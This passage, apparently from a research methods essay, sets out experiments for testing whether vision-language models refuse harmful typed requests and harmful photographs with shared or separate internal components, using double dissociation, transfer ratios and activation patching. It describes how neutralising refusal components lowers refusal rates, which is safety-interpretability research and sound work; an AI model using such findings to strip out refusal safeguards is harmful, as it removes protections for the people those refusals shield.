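The clearest evidence for separate mechanisms would be a double dissociation, in which neutralising each set mainly affects refusal of its own kind of input. The term comes from neuropsychology, where it describes cases such as one patient who understands speech but can barely produce it and another who speaks fluently but barely understands. For example, neutralising the text set might lower refusal by 40 points for typed requests and 5 for photographs, while neutralising the image set might lower it by 3 points for typed requests and 35 for photographs.

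Both results are necessary. The result for the text set alone could arise because refusal of photographs is harder to disturb, or already so rare that it has little room to fall. Neither explanation works if the image set has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues have only one of the two results, because neutralising their image neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures, so they don't show a separate mechanism for pictures. Fu and colleagues' two sets of directions come closer, but both sets had some effect on every test.

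Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the difference is between text and images. Neurons found with typed requests about fraud and neurons found with typed requests about weapons might dissociate too. The experimenter should split the typed requests by topic and run the same test between topics. The gap between text and images is meaningful only if it is larger than the gap between topics.

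Bayat Makou and colleagues have a complementary test for components that appear in only one circuit. They started from a core of connections common to all the circuits, added the ones found only with, say, rare words, and measured how much the model's copying improved for each kind of word. For refusal, the same idea gives

transfer = rise in refusal of photographs / rise in refusal of typed requests

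after adding the components found only with text to the common core. If typed requests gain 30 points and photographs gain 27, the transfer is 0.9 and the "text-only" components are general ones that the photograph search happened to miss. In the copying task, the transfer between kinds of words was 81 to 97%, depending on the model. Random connections added almost nothing.

The small remaining advantage for the original kind of word was no longer reliable when the researchers replaced activations with averages, and it nearly vanished when they used zeros. The advantage therefore probably came from the replacement method. Experimenters who find a similarly small advantage for text should vary the replacement method before calling the components specific to text.

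Researchers still disagree about whether different circuits usually do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that the circuits it found were functionally almost uncorrelated, with an agreement score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The studies used different models, tasks and measures of function, so their results may not actually conflict. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to run the transfer test rather than assume its result.

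Comparing whole components instead of individual connections can also hide differences between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection from a selected component, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Similarly, an attention head could count as shared between text and photographs even if it sends the two kinds of information to different components.

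### 7. Copy activations from the typed run into the photograph run

Suppose a model refuses the typed description of the lock cutting but answers when it gets the photograph. The experimenter runs the typed version and saves one layer's activations at the question's tokens and the last position. The experimenter then runs the photograph version, replacing the activations at the corresponding positions with the saved ones. If the model now refuses, the later layers can turn the signal from text into a refusal even when the input is a photograph.

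Xiao and colleagues got a similar result with an average direction, but an average can't show whether the signal from a particular crime transfers to a photograph of that crime. The matched version tests this and allows better controls.

The question's token positions line up because the question is the same in both runs. The photograph's visual tokens match no words in the description, so they stay unpatched. Patching only the last position would probably miss much of the effect. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) traced how pictures change a model's safety scores and found that visual information enters the text tokens early, and that most of the effect reaches the last position through those tokens.

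The result of patching depends on the layer. In the last layers, the activation at the last position already contains the decision, so copying it transfers the refusal whatever mechanism produced it. Only patches in earlier layers can give evidence about how the model reaches the decision, so the experimenter should test every layer and use the late ones as a check on the method.

Several controls help interpret the result:

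- Copying a run's activations into itself should change nothing. If it does, there is an error in the code.
- Copying from the typed harmless twin shows how much of the effect comes from making the activations more like text.
- Copying from a refused description of a different crime shows whether the signal is about this theft or about harm in general.

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025), a small study of older models, used self-patches and random and shuffled donors as controls, but many studies still omit them.

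A positive result does not prove that the mechanism is shared. The text mechanism is in the decoder during every run, so a signal from text might trigger it during a photograph run even if the model normally refuses photographs with entirely separate parts. The experimenter therefore also needs to patch in the other direction, copying activations from a photograph that the model refuses into the run on the typed harmless twin. If the model then refuses, the experimenter neutralises the late text components and repeats the patch. If the refusal disappears, the photograph's own signal works through the text components. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) patches recent Qwen and Gemma models in both directions, though to study whether they answer from the picture or from prior knowledge.

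The same runs can show whether the early text components respond to photographs at all:

response = (harmful photograph − harmless photograph) / (harmful typed − harmless typed)

where each term is a component's average activation. If a component averages 5 on harmful typed inputs, 1 on harmless typed ones, 2.7 on harmful photographs and 1.5 on harmless ones, its response is 1.2 / 4, or 0.3. Subtracting the harmless photographs removes what all photographs have in common, as recentring does.

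### What each answer predicts

The table leaves out components at the image positions because they will differ from those for words whether or not the model shares safety mechanisms across text and images. "Early" means before the model has combined the evidence of harm, and "late" means the layers that turn that evidence into a refusal.

| Answer | Overlap relative to the ceiling (step 5) | Neutralising each set (step 6) | Copying activations (step 7) |
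|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly shared | High in early and late layers | Either set lowers both kinds of refusal about equally | Few photographs to correct, since the model refuses them as often as text; a photograph's signal needs the late text components |
| Wholly separate | Near zero in early and late layers | Double dissociation in early and late layers | A photograph's signal still causes refusal without the late text components |
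| Separate early, common late | Near zero early, high late | Double dissociation for early components; late ones affect both | The typed signal restores refusal; a photograph's signal needs the late text components; early text components don't respond to photographs |
| Shared, weakly triggered | High in early and late layers, with a lower ceiling for photographs | Either set lowers both, with photographs starting from a lower rate | The typed signal restores refusal; a photograph's signal needs the late text components; early text components respond weakly to photographs |

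Testing the early text components can distinguish two explanations that Li and colleagues' results could not. If the model depends on these components to refuse harmful photographs, and they respond weakly to such photographs, the mechanism is shared but weakly triggered. If neither is true, the model uses other components to recognise harm in photographs.

Real models will probably fall between the rows. A relative overlap of 0.29 fits none of them exactly, and a model might use the same components for text and images to recognise weapons but separate ones to recognise fraud. The experimenter should also report results for each category of harm, because averaging a mixture of shared and separate mechanisms could make it look like one weakly triggered mechanism.

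### 8. Repeat on new data and other kinds of model

A set of components that works only on the pictures used to find it may be responding to something specific to those pictures. This seems to have happened with Li and colleagues' image neurons, while their text neurons generalised better. Neutralising the text neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a new collection.

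Finding components, choosing settings and measuring the final effect should each use separate data. Liu and colleagues' study of object hallucination used 1,000 examples to find components and 500 others to test interventions, with 100 of the 500 reserved for choosing the settings. They then applied those settings unchanged to other benchmarks. The components also affected mistakes about relations between objects, but not about objects' attributes. A refusal circuit might similarly generalize to some kinds of harm and not others.

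Every effect needs a comparison with the effect of the same number of random components from the same layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and every circuit did better than all 100. This comparison matters most for photographs, because models' refusals of them seem easier to disrupt.

Tests should cover late-fusion, early-fusion and cross-attention models. If text and images share more of the safety mechanism in early-fusion models, that would suggest the order of training matters. In cross-attention models, the experimenter has to patch the layers that read from the image. Liu and colleagues' result for Llama 3.2 Vision is a useful check on their method, because the component that contributed most to grounding answers in the image was one of the cross-attention layers built for that purpose.

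### What the design cannot settle

The search above covers only the decoder, so it leaves out the vision encoder and the projector, which Li and colleagues also did not examine. If training taught the encoder to represent weapons distinctively, part of the safety mechanism for pictures would come before every component in the search. Where developers publish versions of a model from before and after safety training, an experimenter could combine the old encoder with the new decoder and check whether the model refuses photographs less often. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 largely avoids the problem because it has no separate encoder.

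Widely distributed mechanisms are also hard to find because the search tests components one at a time. Neutralising larger and larger groups of components might reveal the mechanism, but neutralising large groups damages the model, and at some size neutralising a random group lowers refusal as much as neutralising the chosen one.

Redundancy makes it hard to tell how large a mechanism is and whether it belongs to one modality or both. Liu and colleagues tested for redundancy by restoring a group of components together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was between 7 and 69% of the sum, and 32% on average, because the components restored much of the same information. Removing redundant components together has the opposite result, a joint effect larger than the sum, as with Gong and colleagues' backup heads.

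An experimenter can use both comparisons to detect redundancy between the text and image sets. But if both sets write the same refusal signal whenever the model receives a harmful photograph, there may be no good answer to which set the model uses.

With closed models, outside researchers can run only the first three steps, since the rest, such as searching the model's components, need access to activations that only the developers have. Even those three steps may measure a company's separate moderation filter instead of the model, because the filter can refuse a photograph before the model processes it. Some companies let customers train their models further, which would allow a test of whether text-only safety training carries over to photographs, but that test has the problems of any transfer experiment.
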